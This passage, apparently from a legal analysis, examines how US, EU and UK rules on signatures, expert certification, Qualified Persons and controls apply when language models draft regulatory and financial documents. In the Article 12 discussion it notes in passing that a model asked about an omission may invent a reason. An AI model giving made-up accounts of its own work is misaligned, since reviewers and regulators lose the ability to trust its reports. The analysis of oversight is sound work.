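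### What counts as adequate review

The FDA told Purolea what a review must achieve but not how to carry one out, and even the aim is ambiguous. If "to ensure they were accurate" describes the purpose of the review, a careful reviewer who misses an error has still complied. If it describes a required result, any error shows that the review was inadequate, and the duty to review comes close to a guarantee that the document is accurate. The first reading fits the regulations better, because section 211.22(a) allows for errors and requires the company to investigate them.

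Section 211.25 of the regulations requires people to have the education, training or experience to do their assigned tasks, which would seem to exclude a reviewer who doesn't know what process validation is. For computer systems, section 211.68(b) bases the amount of checking on the system's "complexity and reliability". A language model is very complex, and its reliability on one company's specifications is hard to establish in advance, so this rule suggests that it needs more checking than an ordinary database.

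The standard for laboratory records is more explicit. Part 11 Solutions' *Data Integrity and Compliance FDA Guidance*, a software vendor's copy of FDA guidance, quotes a requirement to review them for "accuracy, completeness, and compliance with established standards". The FDA's instruction to Purolea covered accuracy and compliance but did not mention completeness, although the most serious problem the FDA linked to the AI agent was a missing requirement.

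Reviewers may have no source against which to check some AI-written figures. A master record must state the highest and lowest yields that the company will accept without an investigation. If a model sets those limits too wide, staff may fail to investigate a batch in which an ingredient was lost or added twice. A reviewer can easily confirm that the record contains both limits, but needs data from earlier batches to judge whether they are right, and the model may have produced them without any such data. Section 211.110(b) requires companies, where possible, to derive the limits they apply during production from the past performance of the process. A limit that a model made up would fail that requirement even if it were sensible.

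The FDA's drug centre plans guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026), but the centre doesn't have to issue it. The guidance's title may refer to "super intelligence", the term that FDA (2026) adopted for AI in new publications from 16 November under an executive order. Software assurance concerns whether a system works as intended, not what a person must do with its output. The next section covers the European Union's draft rules on human review, along with its medicines law. For now, a US quality unit has to decide for itself whether an AI-written yield limit needs a read-through, a comparison with past batches or a fresh calculation.

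## Signature by a qualified expert: medicines in the European Union

A US drug company can authorise almost any official to sign Form 356h, whatever that person knows about medicine. In the European Union, someone trained in the relevant subject must also sign parts of the application. This is expert certification, in which the signature matters because of the signer's training. When a toxicologist signs a summary of animal studies, the regulator knows that someone able to recognise a worrying result has signed the company's account. A lawyer's signature on the same summary would give the regulator much less assurance, even if the lawyer had read it more carefully.

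Expert certification suits statements that nobody can confirm by looking up a figure. If nine of 400 patients have raised liver enzymes, anyone can check that a summary repeats the number correctly, but it takes judgement to decide whether nine is a reason for concern, given the patients' ages and the other drugs they took.

### The expert's signature under Article 12

Article 12 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the EU's main law on medicines for people, requires applicants to have the dossier's detailed summaries "drawn up and signed by experts" before submitting them. The experts must have the training or professional background for the task, and a short CV must list each expert's qualifications.

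The summaries cover the medicine's quality, the animal studies and the clinical trials. Under Annex I to the directive, the experts must address the critical issues and point out everything relevant to the evaluation, rather than just abstract the data. They must also declare any professional relationship with the applicant, so a company can use its own employees if they declare it.

Article 12 doesn't prescribe any wording for the signature. In the European Commission's standard form, each expert declares that they have performed the duties set out in Article 12 and Annex I. They declare this without a qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge", but they don't declare that the summary is true. The FDA's Class III device certification is similar in that its signatory certifies having made a search.

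The CV shows whether the expert knows the subject, and that knowledge helps with some of a language model's errors more than others. A toxicologist will probably notice an impossible dose. But they have to check the source, like anyone else, to catch a plausible dose that the model copied from the wrong table or an invented article with a believable title.

### Has an expert "drawn up" a model's draft?

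Suppose a model writes a clinical overview from a company's trial reports. A physician with 20 years' experience spends two days on the draft, corrects several doses, softens a claim about elderly patients and signs it. Article 12 doesn't define "drawn up", which can be read in two ways.

On the stricter reading, the expert must be the author. The article requires summaries that experts have drawn up and signed, and if signing someone else's text were enough, "drawn up" would add nothing. Annex I also describes the summaries as reports of the experts' own findings, and experts can hardly report findings they didn't make. On this reading, the physician only edited the overview, so the applicant has breached Article 12 and the physician's declaration is false.

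On the looser reading, an expert draws up a document by settling its content and adopting it, whoever wrote the first version. The stricter reading would also make much of medical writers' ordinary work unlawful. The article's history gives the looser reading some support. Until 2004, the article listed the experts' duties, which included carrying out the work of their own discipline and describing the results objectively, but the EU then replaced the list with the present, shorter text.

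The looser reading is probably better, because the regulator needs a qualified person's assessment and has little reason to care who typed it. But an expert who adopts a draft as their own assessment has to consider what it leaves out as well as what it says, because much of the judgement in a summary lies in deciding what to include. If the model left out a small trial in which three patients developed jaundice, a physician who worked only from the draft never decided whether that trial mattered. A human writer could at least explain the omission, but a model asked about it may make up a reason.

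A workable test would therefore be whether the expert went back to the trial reports and decided for themselves what the summary had to cover. A physician who spent two days only editing the draft would fail this test. The regulator couldn't tell whether the expert had passed, because the CV, declaration and signature would look the same either way.

The expert's duty is clearer for published literature. A company can sometimes rely on published literature instead of its own trials if the active substance has been in well-established medical use in the EU for at least ten years. Article 12 then requires the experts to justify any use of that literature. Nobody can justify relying on an article that doesn't exist, so an invented reference would show that the experts had failed in this duty, whoever counts as the author.

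A reform of EU medicines law will replace Directive 2001/83/EC, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The European Parliament gave the reform final approval on 25 November 2026, as reported in The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). According to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, the new rules will apply from 2028, after member states have updated their national laws.

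It is uncertain whether the new directive keeps the expert's signature, or the words "drawn up". Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) lists the aims of the new rules as preventing shortages, improving access and boosting innovation. None of these is an obvious reason to drop the signature, but general aims are weak evidence about a single article. Until the new rules apply, companies have to follow Article 12.

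### "Factually correct" before submission

Article 12 doesn't mention software. The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) addresses AI-written text, but only for product information, which includes the prescribing information for doctors and the leaflet in the box. Section 2.3.5 calls for "close human supervision" when a company uses AI to draft, compile, edit, translate, tailor or review these documents. Because language models tend to produce plausible but wrong or incomplete text, the company also needs a quality review to ensure that all model-generated text is "both factually and syntactically correct" before it goes to the regulator.

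The EMA requires an accurate result, so a company falls short if its pharmacist compares every line of an AI-written leaflet with its source but misses one wrong dose, however serious the effort. Using a second model to check the first doesn't remove the need for a person, because reviewing is one of the uses of AI that require supervision.

The standard may be hardest to meet in translation. A medicine authorised for the whole EU needs product information in more than 20 languages. If a model weakens "do not take" to "avoid taking" in the Estonian leaflet, a signatory who reads only English cannot catch the error. The EMA doesn't specify who should supervise the model or what qualifications they need.

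The paper warns that a model's output may be incomplete, but it requires only that the text be correct. A leaflet that omits a warning about pregnancy could meet that requirement if every sentence in it were true.

The reflection paper is guidance, so departing from it doesn't in itself break the law. But Article 26 of the directive, which binds companies through national law, makes the applicant responsible for the accuracy of the documents and data it submits, with no exception for mistakes made despite taking care. The company was already responsible for a wrong dose in the leaflet, and the paper mainly adds an instruction to carry out a review that would catch it. The company is equally responsible for detailed summaries and study reports, but section 2.3.5 doesn't mention them, so the instruction doesn't cover them.

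EMA's later *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), a joint text with the FDA, is less specific about people. None of its ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence makes a named person responsible or mentions a signature. One calls for oversight in proportion to the risk, and another for assessments of "the complete system including human-AI interactions", which suggests measuring how many errors get past the model and its reviewer together.

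### Draft Annex 22 and the human in the loop

European regulators have proposed keeping language models out of the most sensitive work in medicines factories. The proposal is a new annex to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which cover largely the same subjects as the FDA's manufacturing regulations. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it from July to October 2025.

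PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* treats an application as critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A company could use a model in a critical application only if the model has stopped learning and always gives the same output for the same input. Generative models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A company could use them for other work if qualified and trained staff are always responsible for ensuring that the output suits its purpose. The draft calls this arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that a qualified person must assess the output before anyone uses it.

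It is unclear whether drafting records counts as a critical use. An error in a master production record could harm patients. But the draft doesn't define "direct", so a company could argue that the model's impact is not direct because a person approves the record before anyone follows it. If inspectors accepted this argument, a company could make almost any use non-critical by adding a reviewer, and the bar would have little effect. If they rejected it, the draft would be stricter than the FDA, which told Purolea how to keep using AI agents to draft such records.

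The draft gives more detail on human review of the models it allows in critical work. A company may test such a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but must then monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". It must also keep records of the reviews, and in some cases the person may have to check every output. Companies using generative models in non-critical work "may" consider these principles where applicable.

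A reviewer who checks every output can still miss an error that shows only across many of them. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of deviations (departures from the approved process). Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A periodic review then found that one site's deviations had always been rated medium or low, though some should have been high risk. The model had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it scored events low when words such as "sterile" were absent.

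This is one consultant's account of one client, without figures. It is still a useful warning about expert certification, because the reviewers were presumably qualified and had looked at the outputs. They needed to compare a few months of results, which reviewers can't do when approving a single item.

The proposed ban has met considerable resistance. Its critics can point out that people are not deterministic either. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) observes that manufacturers already manage variable human workers through training, procedures and monitoring. He argues that manufacturers should qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task. But he also explains why generative models are harder to control than people or ordinary software. A manufacturer usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't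 show that its test cases were new to the model. A supplier may change the model without the manufacturer noticing. A reviewer sees only the finished text and has no reliable trace of how the model produced it.

The EMA has since reopened the question. According to *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency's page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI in manufacturing. The agency asked experts what safeguards could make this acceptable, how much human oversight would still be necessary, and whether that oversight would be enough to ensure accuracy and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be sufficient.

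Human oversight and accountability was one of six topics on the workshop's open first day. According to the EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry and professional associations were to present all six. The drafting group met in private on the second day to review what it had heard. The EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but its questions don't show which position it favours.

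In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year. By June, publication had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI. The annex was still a consultation draft when Bhandari wrote about it on 4 November 2026. The bar on generative models has therefore never been in force, and the final text may relax it.

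### The Qualified Person

The strongest form of personal sign-off in EU medicines law, certification by a Qualified Person (QP), is much older than any of these AI texts. A manufacturer can't release a batch of medicine for sale until a QP has certified it. Article 12 doesn't specify which qualifications an expert needs, but the directive sets out a QP's in detail, including a degree in pharmacy, chemistry, medicine or a related subject and, in most cases, at least two years' practical experience with authorised manufacturers. Every manufacturer must have at least one QP permanently at its disposal.

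Under Article 51 of the directive, the QP certifies that the manufacturer made and checked a specific batch in compliance with the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The QP must record this in a register rather than file it, and the register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. The directive doesn't limit the certification to the best of the QP's knowledge.

No one person could witness everything behind that claim. One batch may involve an ingredient from India, tablets made in Ireland and packaging in Spain. Annex 16 to the GMP guidelines therefore lets the QP delegate many tasks to trained staff or outside parties, though not the certification itself. The QP may also rely on audits by others and on confirmations from other QPs for particular stages. The QP has to rely on the company's quality system too, and under the annex should have continuing assurance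 that this reliance is well founded.

A QP may soon have to decide whether to trust a model's summary of a batch record. The reflection paper says the use of AI in manufacturing, including batch release, is expected to increase. Annex 16 doesn't mention AI. A model is neither trained staff nor an outside party, so the QP would have to treat it as part of the quality system and have grounds for thinking that it works. If the summary listed no deviations and the QP certified the batch on that basis, a missed deviation could make the certification false, even if the QP sincerely believed it.

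The QP also doesn't assess whether the marketing authorisation itself is sound when certifying a batch. Suppose a model put too loose an impurity limit in the dossier, the expert missed it and the authority approved it. A QP could then correctly certify batches that met that limit. The expert's review of the dossier is therefore important even though a QP signs for every batch.

A QP faces more personal risk than an expert does under Article 12. Article 52 of the directive requires member states to enforce QPs' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. Member states may suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary or administrative proceedings begin, and a suspended QP can't certify batches. Whether a QP can also be fined or prosecuted depends on national law. Article 12 sets no penalty for an expert who signs a summary without drawing it up, although national laws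 on fraud or false statements might apply.

### What a company risks with a misleading dossier

The EU's own penalties for a false dossier apply to the company. An authority can refuse an application whose documents don't meet the requirements. Under Article 116 of the directive, it can also suspend, revoke or vary an existing authorisation if the particulars supporting the application were incorrect. The authority doesn't have to show that anyone lied, or that the company's own staff made the error.

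In January 2015, the EMA recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of generic medicines that companies had tested at a site run by GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, India. French inspectors had found that staff had manipulated heart tracings in several studies. The EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. The companies holding the authorisations stood to lose sales because the supporting data were unreliable, regardless of what their experts had believed when they signed.

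For medicines authorised for the whole EU, the Commission can also fine companies under Regulation 658/2007 for, among other things, submitting incomplete or inaccurate information in the application. The maximum fine is 5% of the company's annual EU turnover, and if the breach continues, the Commission can add daily payments of up to 2.5% of average daily turnover. The Commission can impose a fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, whereas a suspension under Article 116 does not require fault.

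Negligence is much easier to prove than the knowing falsehood that section 1001 requires in the United States. A company that submitted a model's draft without comparing it with the trial data would struggle to argue that it had taken proper care, particularly after the EMA warned in 2024 that such drafts can be plausible but wrong. But only companies that already hold an EU-wide authorisation can be fined. If the EMA catches the error during its first assessment, the applicant faces questions or a refusal instead. In 2012 the EMA opened the first inquiry under the regulation, which concerned Roche's reporting of side effects rather than a false application.

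## Certifying the controls behind a report: financial supervisors

The chief executive of a company with 200 subsidiaries can't check every figure in its annual report. The figures come from hundreds of ledgers, and the largest listed companies in the United States must file within 60 days of the financial year's end. US law therefore requires a certification of controls, in which the signatory vouches for both a document's content and the process that produced it. A control is any procedure a company uses to prevent or catch errors, such as having a second accountant compare each table with the ledger.

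Certifying the controls suits AI drafting better than simply certifying that the report is true, because a company can check whether its controls would catch a wrong sentence without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. But sound controls can still miss an error, and a company can have impressive controls on paper that nobody follows.

### The section 302 certification

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer each to certify every annual and quarterly report. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) implemented the requirement a month later. Its *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) revised the wording, and the certification now has five paragraphs.

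| Paragraph | What the officer certifies | Knowledge qualifier | When an AI-drafted passage engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has reviewed the report | None | Always |
| 2 | The report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission | "Based on my knowledge" | If the passage gets something material wrong or leaves it out |
| 3 | The financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition, results and cash flows | "Based on my knowledge" | If the passage reports or explains financial results |
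| 4 | The officers are responsible for the controls, designed them or supervised their design, evaluated the disclosure controls, and reported their conclusions and any material change in internal control | None | If the company relies on an AI tool, or on a check of its output, to get the report right |
| 5 | The officers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in internal control, and about any fraud by people with a significant role in it | None, but "based on our most recent evaluation" | If the evaluation finds a serious weakness in how the company uses or checks AI |

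Officers may not change the certification's wording in any respect, so an officer who knows that a model drafted the section on business risks can't exclude that section. The eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports* also prohibits officers from having someone else sign for them under a power of attorney. This rule avoids the problem with BioNTech's Form 356h, which left it unclear whose knowledge the signature referred to.

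The claim of review is unqualified and undefined, as on Form 356h. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, an article for practitioners, advises officers to read and understand the entire filing and to be able to give a basis for believing each statement in it. This is good advice, but it goes beyond the words "I have reviewed this report". The SEC described the work as "reading and thinking critically about" each report and estimated that it would add five hours for a foreign company's annual report, which is too little time to trace every statement in a long report to its source.

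The SEC interprets fair presentation broadly. An officer can't satisfy paragraph 3 merely by following accounting standards, because the financial information as a whole must give investors a materially accurate and complete picture. That information includes management's discussion and analysis, the company's narrative explanation of its results, which is an obvious place to use a language model.

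The certification covers a company's annual and quarterly reports. It doesn't cover current reports on Form 8-K, which companies use for earnings announcements, although the company's disclosure controls must cover those too. It also doesn't cover the interactive data file, in which each figure carries a machine-readable tag. If an AI model tags a figure as the wrong item, investors' software may misread the accounts even though everything the officers certified is correct.

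### One wrong explanation

Suppose a model drafts management's discussion for a furniture maker and attributes a fall in profit margins to freight costs, when the real cause is a write-down of unsold sofas. The finance chief reads the passage, finds it plausible and signs.

The finance chief did review the report, as the certification claims. The explanation is false and probably material, but the finance chief didn't know that, so the statements in paragraphs 2 and 3 are honest. So far, the result is the same as for a drug company official who signs Form 356h without noticing an invented study.

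Under paragraph 4, the finance chief has also certified that the officers evaluated the company's disclosure controls and reported their conclusions. If nobody at the company compares the model's explanations with the ledger, the finance chief will struggle to explain why they concluded that the controls were effective. An investigator can ask for the records of the evaluation, just as the FDA could ask for the records of a search under the Class III device certification.

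Even so, the officers certify in paragraph 4 that they evaluated the controls and reported their conclusions, which isn't a guarantee. An honest mistake after a genuine evaluation doesn't make the certification false. One error also doesn't prove that the controls were deficient. In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim about disclosure controls because the company had a system for escalating security incidents, and misclassifying two of them didn't show that the system was defective.

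The officers' conclusion may also not cover a newly adopted drafting tool. Under FindLaw's *(Item 307) Disclosure controls and procedures*, the officers give that conclusion as of the end of the period the report covers. A company whose year ends on 31 December writes its annual report in January and February. If it adopts a drafting tool in January, the conclusion describes controls that didn't yet include the tool. The officers must still have designed controls that bring material information to them while the company is preparing the report.

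### When an AI tool becomes part of the controls

The certification covers two overlapping sets of controls. Disclosure controls are meant to ensure that the company records, processes, summarises and reports everything it has to disclose on time, including non-financial information. Internal control over financial reporting is meant to make the accounts reliable. Section 404 of the Act requires management to assess internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on it. Management can't call it effective if it has a material weakness, which is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement.

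Whether an AI tool is part of these controls depends on what the company relies on it to do. If a model drafts the paragraph on margins and an accountant checks it against the ledger, the accountant's check is the control. But if the company replaces the accountant with a second model, that model becomes the control, and the officers need evidence that it works.

A model that reads lawsuits and contracts and chooses which ones to show to senior management has a more sensitive role. If it misses a lawsuit, the report may not mention the lawsuit at all, leaving no faulty sentence for a reviewer to find. A model that proposes journal entries falls under internal control over financial reporting, because its output enters the books. An analyst who pastes draft results into a public chatbot may well have bypassed a control.

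*When AI Writes the Number* (Sampath, 2026) similarly distinguishes tools that support a person's decision from tools whose output becomes part of the record. Sampath, a manager at a large accounting and consulting firm, describes a client that automatically approved payments if they met certain thresholds. The payments met every threshold, but the underlying data were wrong, so the client overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others. The control checked only whether the thresholds were met, not whether the data were correct, and the errors went into the ledger that an officer would later rely on.

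Sampath argues that an officer needs a "reasonable basis" for certifying, which an unexplained model output can't provide. That phrase isn't in the certification, and paragraphs 2 and 3 require only that the officer's statements match what they know. But an officer does need some basis for the conclusion on controls. For AI tools, Sampath suggests documenting every automated decision point and what each reviewer must see and keep.

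Adopting a tool can require disclosure, because the officers must report any change during the quarter that has materially affected internal control over financial reporting, or is reasonably likely to. A model that takes over a large company's account reconciliations might well count. It is less clear whether a supplier's update to a model would count, especially if the company doesn't know about it.

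### The criminal certification

Section 906 of the Act requires a separate certificate with every periodic report that contains financial statements. In it, the two officers state that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's financial condition and results. The statute does not limit this statement to what the officers know, although many companies add that qualifier.

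To convict an officer under section 906, a prosecutor must prove that the officer certified a report knowing that it didn't meet the standard. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the officer also acted wilfully. An officer who carelessly signs a model's false explanation therefore isn't guilty under section 906, even if the certificate has no qualifier and its statement is wrong.

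Richard Scrushy, the founder of the Alabama hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under section 906. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud that inflated earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part and testified against him. One of them, Weston Smith, admitted to falsely certifying a report. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including false certification.

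Juries don't give reasons, so the acquittal set no precedent about what section 906 means. Before the trial, the judge had rejected an argument that the section was unconstitutionally vague. In 2009 an Alabama judge hearing a shareholders' lawsuit found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. A civil court needs less proof than a criminal one, which may explain part of the difference. The criminal case shows that a signed certificate won't necessarily convince a jury that a chief executive knew what was in the accounts, even when five finance chiefs testify. If the error had come from a model and no subordinate had known about it, a prosecutor would have even less evidence.

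### Sub-certification

Officers can't evaluate the controls of a large company alone, so most of them collect sub-certifications, which are internal statements from subordinates about their own areas. The SEC doesn't require this, and in 2002 it declined to prescribe any particular procedure. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports a survey of 102 companies, nearly all of them listed, which the accounting firm conducted with the Society for Corporate Governance in late 2025. It found that 92% used sub-certifications. The process usually works as follows:

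1. After the quarter ends, the finance department sends out a questionnaire. Half of the companies send it to between 11 and 30 people, and a quarter to more than 50.
2. The recipients confirm that they have followed the internal controls in their area (a question at 85% of companies) and the relevant rules (82%). Many must also report events since the quarter ended (58%). Nearly nine in ten companies allow two weeks or less for this.
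3. The finance department chases late replies, mostly through informal reminders, and passes any concerns to accountants or lawyers.
4. The results go to the chief executive and finance chief before they sign. Some companies also send them to the disclosure committee, a group of managers who decide what the company must disclose, but 44% run the two processes separately.

Only 3% of companies in the survey, or about three companies, ask whether AI contributed to a disclosure or to the information behind it. A conscientious manager might mention a problem with an AI tool when answering the general question about controls, but only if they thought the tool was relevant to a control.

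US companies may also be collecting most of their assurances from people who are less likely to know that a model wrote the text. Executives other than the chief executive and finance chief sub-certify at 71% of companies and senior vice-presidents at 66%, but managers do so at only 9%. In the FRC's British survey, senior staff reported AI drafting less often than junior staff did, though the same may not be true in the United States. Half of the companies do include control owners, the employees who run specific controls, and they may know more.

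Many respondents said that sub-certification had never or only rarely raised a concern. This could mean that their controls work or that people sign the form as a matter of routine, and the survey results fit either explanation. One respondent said that the process prompts conversations and edits to draft disclosures even when nobody raises a formal concern, so counting concerns probably understates its value. Only 3% of companies require regular training.

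### False certifications and lost bonuses

Criminal prosecutors enforce section 906, but the SEC can bring a civil case over a false section 302 certification. The leading decision is *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), from the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. The SEC had accused Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and chief financial officer of the water treatment company Basin Water, of reporting millions of dollars in revenue that the company hadn't earned. A trial judge found for both men. The appeals court set that judgment aside and sent the case back for a jury trial.

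The court ruled that the SEC's certification rule, Rule 13a-14, can be used against an officer who signs a false certification as well as one who fails to sign. A requirement to certify would mean little if a false certification satisfied it. The court didn't decide whether Jensen and Tekulve had certified anything false. Paragraphs 2 and 3 cover only what the officer knows, so the furniture maker's finance chief would still have a good defence on them.

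The court also ruled on section 304 of the Act. If a company has to correct its published accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and finance chief must repay the bonuses they received and the profits they made from selling its shares in the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out. The court held that they must repay this money even if the misconduct was committed by others at the company.

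This duty to repay comes from holding the job, not from signing, so a knowledge qualifier can't protect against it. It still requires misconduct by someone, and a model's undetected error might not count as misconduct. An SEC rule adopted in 2022 closes most of that gap for listed companies. They must recover any executive bonus that was too high because of an accounting error, regardless of fault and whether a person or a model made the error.

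The SEC has seldom pursued officers over the certification alone. According to Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), the cases up to then had involved an underlying fraud or another significant failing. Companies are at greater risk of enforcement over their controls. In 2021 First American Financial, a property title insurer, paid a penalty of nearly $500,000 because the executives responsible for its public statements about a security flaw didn't know that its security staff had found the flaw months earlier. Senior managers who don't know how their staff use AI could leave a company in a similar position. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) notes that the SEC announced a new enforcement unit for financial reporting in August 2026, so more accounting cases may follow.

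### Bank directors and the Call Report

US banks file a quarterly Call Report, a set of schedules on their loans, deposits, capital and income. The chief financial officer attests that the report follows the regulators' instructions and is "true and correct to the best of my knowledge and belief". Two or three directors, depending on the type of bank, must also declare that they have examined the report and attest that it is correct.

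Directors don't normally prepare the report, so their signatures bring in people with some distance from the work. But an outside director who attends one board meeting a month is unlikely to notice that a model has put a group of property loans in the wrong category. The directors' claim to have examined the report is as unqualified and vague as the claim of review on Form 356h.

Neither attestation mentions controls, although the form states that directors and senior managers are responsible for them. Controls matter more if the report is wrong. A national bank faces the lowest level of penalty for an error if it maintains "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid" such errors and can prove that the error was inadvertent. The penalties rise steeply if it submitted a false report knowingly or with reckless disregard for its accuracy. A bank that let a model classify its loans would therefore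 want to keep evidence of how it checked the classifications.

Banks send the data to regulators electronically but normally keep the signed page in their own files, so the signature is closer to a required record than to part of the filing.

### Senior managers in Britain

The United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, relies much less on signatures. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document that sets out which parts of the business they answer for. At a bank, one of them must be responsible for the integrity of its financial information and regulatory reporting. (The "certification" in the regime's name is the firm's annual confirmation that certain other staff are fit for their jobs. It doesn't certify any document.)

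To hold a senior manager liable under the regime's duty of responsibility, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, must show that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened;
- the manager didn't take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

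Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in May 2016, two months after the regime began, it passed a law that put the burden of proof on the regulators instead.

Suppose a model leaves a large loan out of a bank's regulatory return. Under a US-style certification, the finance chief could reply that they didn't know. Under the British regime that answer isn't enough, because the regulator can ask whether a reasonable finance chief would have found out how the bank produced the return and arranged for someone to check it. This applies even if the finance chief never signed or saw the return. But a manager who set up sensible checks isn't liable just because those checks missed one error.

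The PRA has applied a reasonable-steps test to reliance on a supplier. In 2023 it fined Carlos Abarca, TSB Bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system in 2018 that locked many customers out of their accounts. The bank's main supplier had confirmed it was ready, and the PRA found that Abarca hadn't done enough to make sure the bank had good grounds for accepting this. The case was about a conduct rule with a similar test, not the duty of responsibility itself, and it didn't involve AI. But a manager who accepts a software vendor's assurance about a drafting model could face the same test.

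The regime's weakness is that a regulator has to work out what was reasonable after something has gone wrong, whereas US officers must sign a conclusion about controls every quarter. Britain has moved a little towards the American approach for listed companies. For financial years starting in 2026, the UK Corporate Governance Code asks the board to declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective. The whole board makes the declaration, and a company can omit it if it explains why.

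### Rules and speeches on AI

None of these duties is specific to AI, and supervisors' statements about AI since 2025 have mostly been reminders that existing rules still apply. In June 2025 an SEC accounting official told a conference that companies should assess the risks of AI tools and be able to retrace their steps, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). A year later Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the agency, said the technology was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance, according to Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. He asked whether managers knew what AI their outside service providers used and how often they updated their risk assessments now that employees at every level were trying new tools.

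On 3 December 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a fuller set of reminders. Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agency posted them among its speeches and statements, so they aren't a rule. According to a Chinese summary, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl says management remains responsible for the accounts and controls and can't pass that responsibility to a technology supplier. He also says companies should increase human review while a system's reliability is unproven, and he regards over-reliance on AI as a failure of human accountability.

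The chair of the US audit regulator said in September that AI can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, advises auditors to establish early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). In Britain, the FRC issued guidance on AI in audits in June 2025 that added no new requirements. It also found that the largest audit firms generally didn't formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

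The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has binding rules that apply to AI-written text, although it wrote them for people. A qualified supervisor must approve most marketing material for ordinary investors before the firm uses it, whether or not a model drafted it. Nobody can approve a chatbot's individual replies in advance, so a firm has to rely mainly on its supervisory procedures for those. The firm's chief executive must certify every year that the firm has processes for maintaining and testing such procedures. In December 2025, FINRA warned in its annual oversight report about AI agents acting without human approval and suggested that firms consider where to have a human oversee them, but the report creates no new obligations.

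The FCA said in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the senior managers regime. A parliamentary committee objected in January 2026 that this left managers unsure what was expected of them, and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects them to have about AI systems. The request was justified, because 46% of firms in a 2024 survey by the FCA and the Bank of England said they only partly understood the AI they were using. A manager at such a firm can't easily tell which steps would count as reasonable under the regime.

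Hohl's statement goes further than the others by accepting that companies may gradually stop having people verify every AI output in real time, provided that human oversight continues and management stays responsible for the system's design, use, output and monitoring. The FDA, by contrast, told Purolea that a person must review and clear any output its AI agents produced for manufacturing work. Under Hohl's approach, an officer's conclusion about controls would come to depend more on test results and error rates than on reviewers' initials, so an officer who didn't know the system's error rate would have very little to evaluate.

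## Reasonable care in customs declarations

An importer who honestly believes that a tariff code is right can still face a penalty if it is wrong, because reasonable care depends on what the importer did. The standard is the effort a prudent person would make, and a court can find that the importer did too little to meet it.

A sales manager who asks a chatbot for the tariff code of a bicycle light and copies the answer into a customs declaration probably hasn't used reasonable care, even if the manager has no doubts about the code. A prudent importer would have compared it with the published tariff. Classification can be a hard legal question, and the standard also protects importers who research it properly but still choose the wrong code. They may owe more duty but shouldn't owe a penalty.

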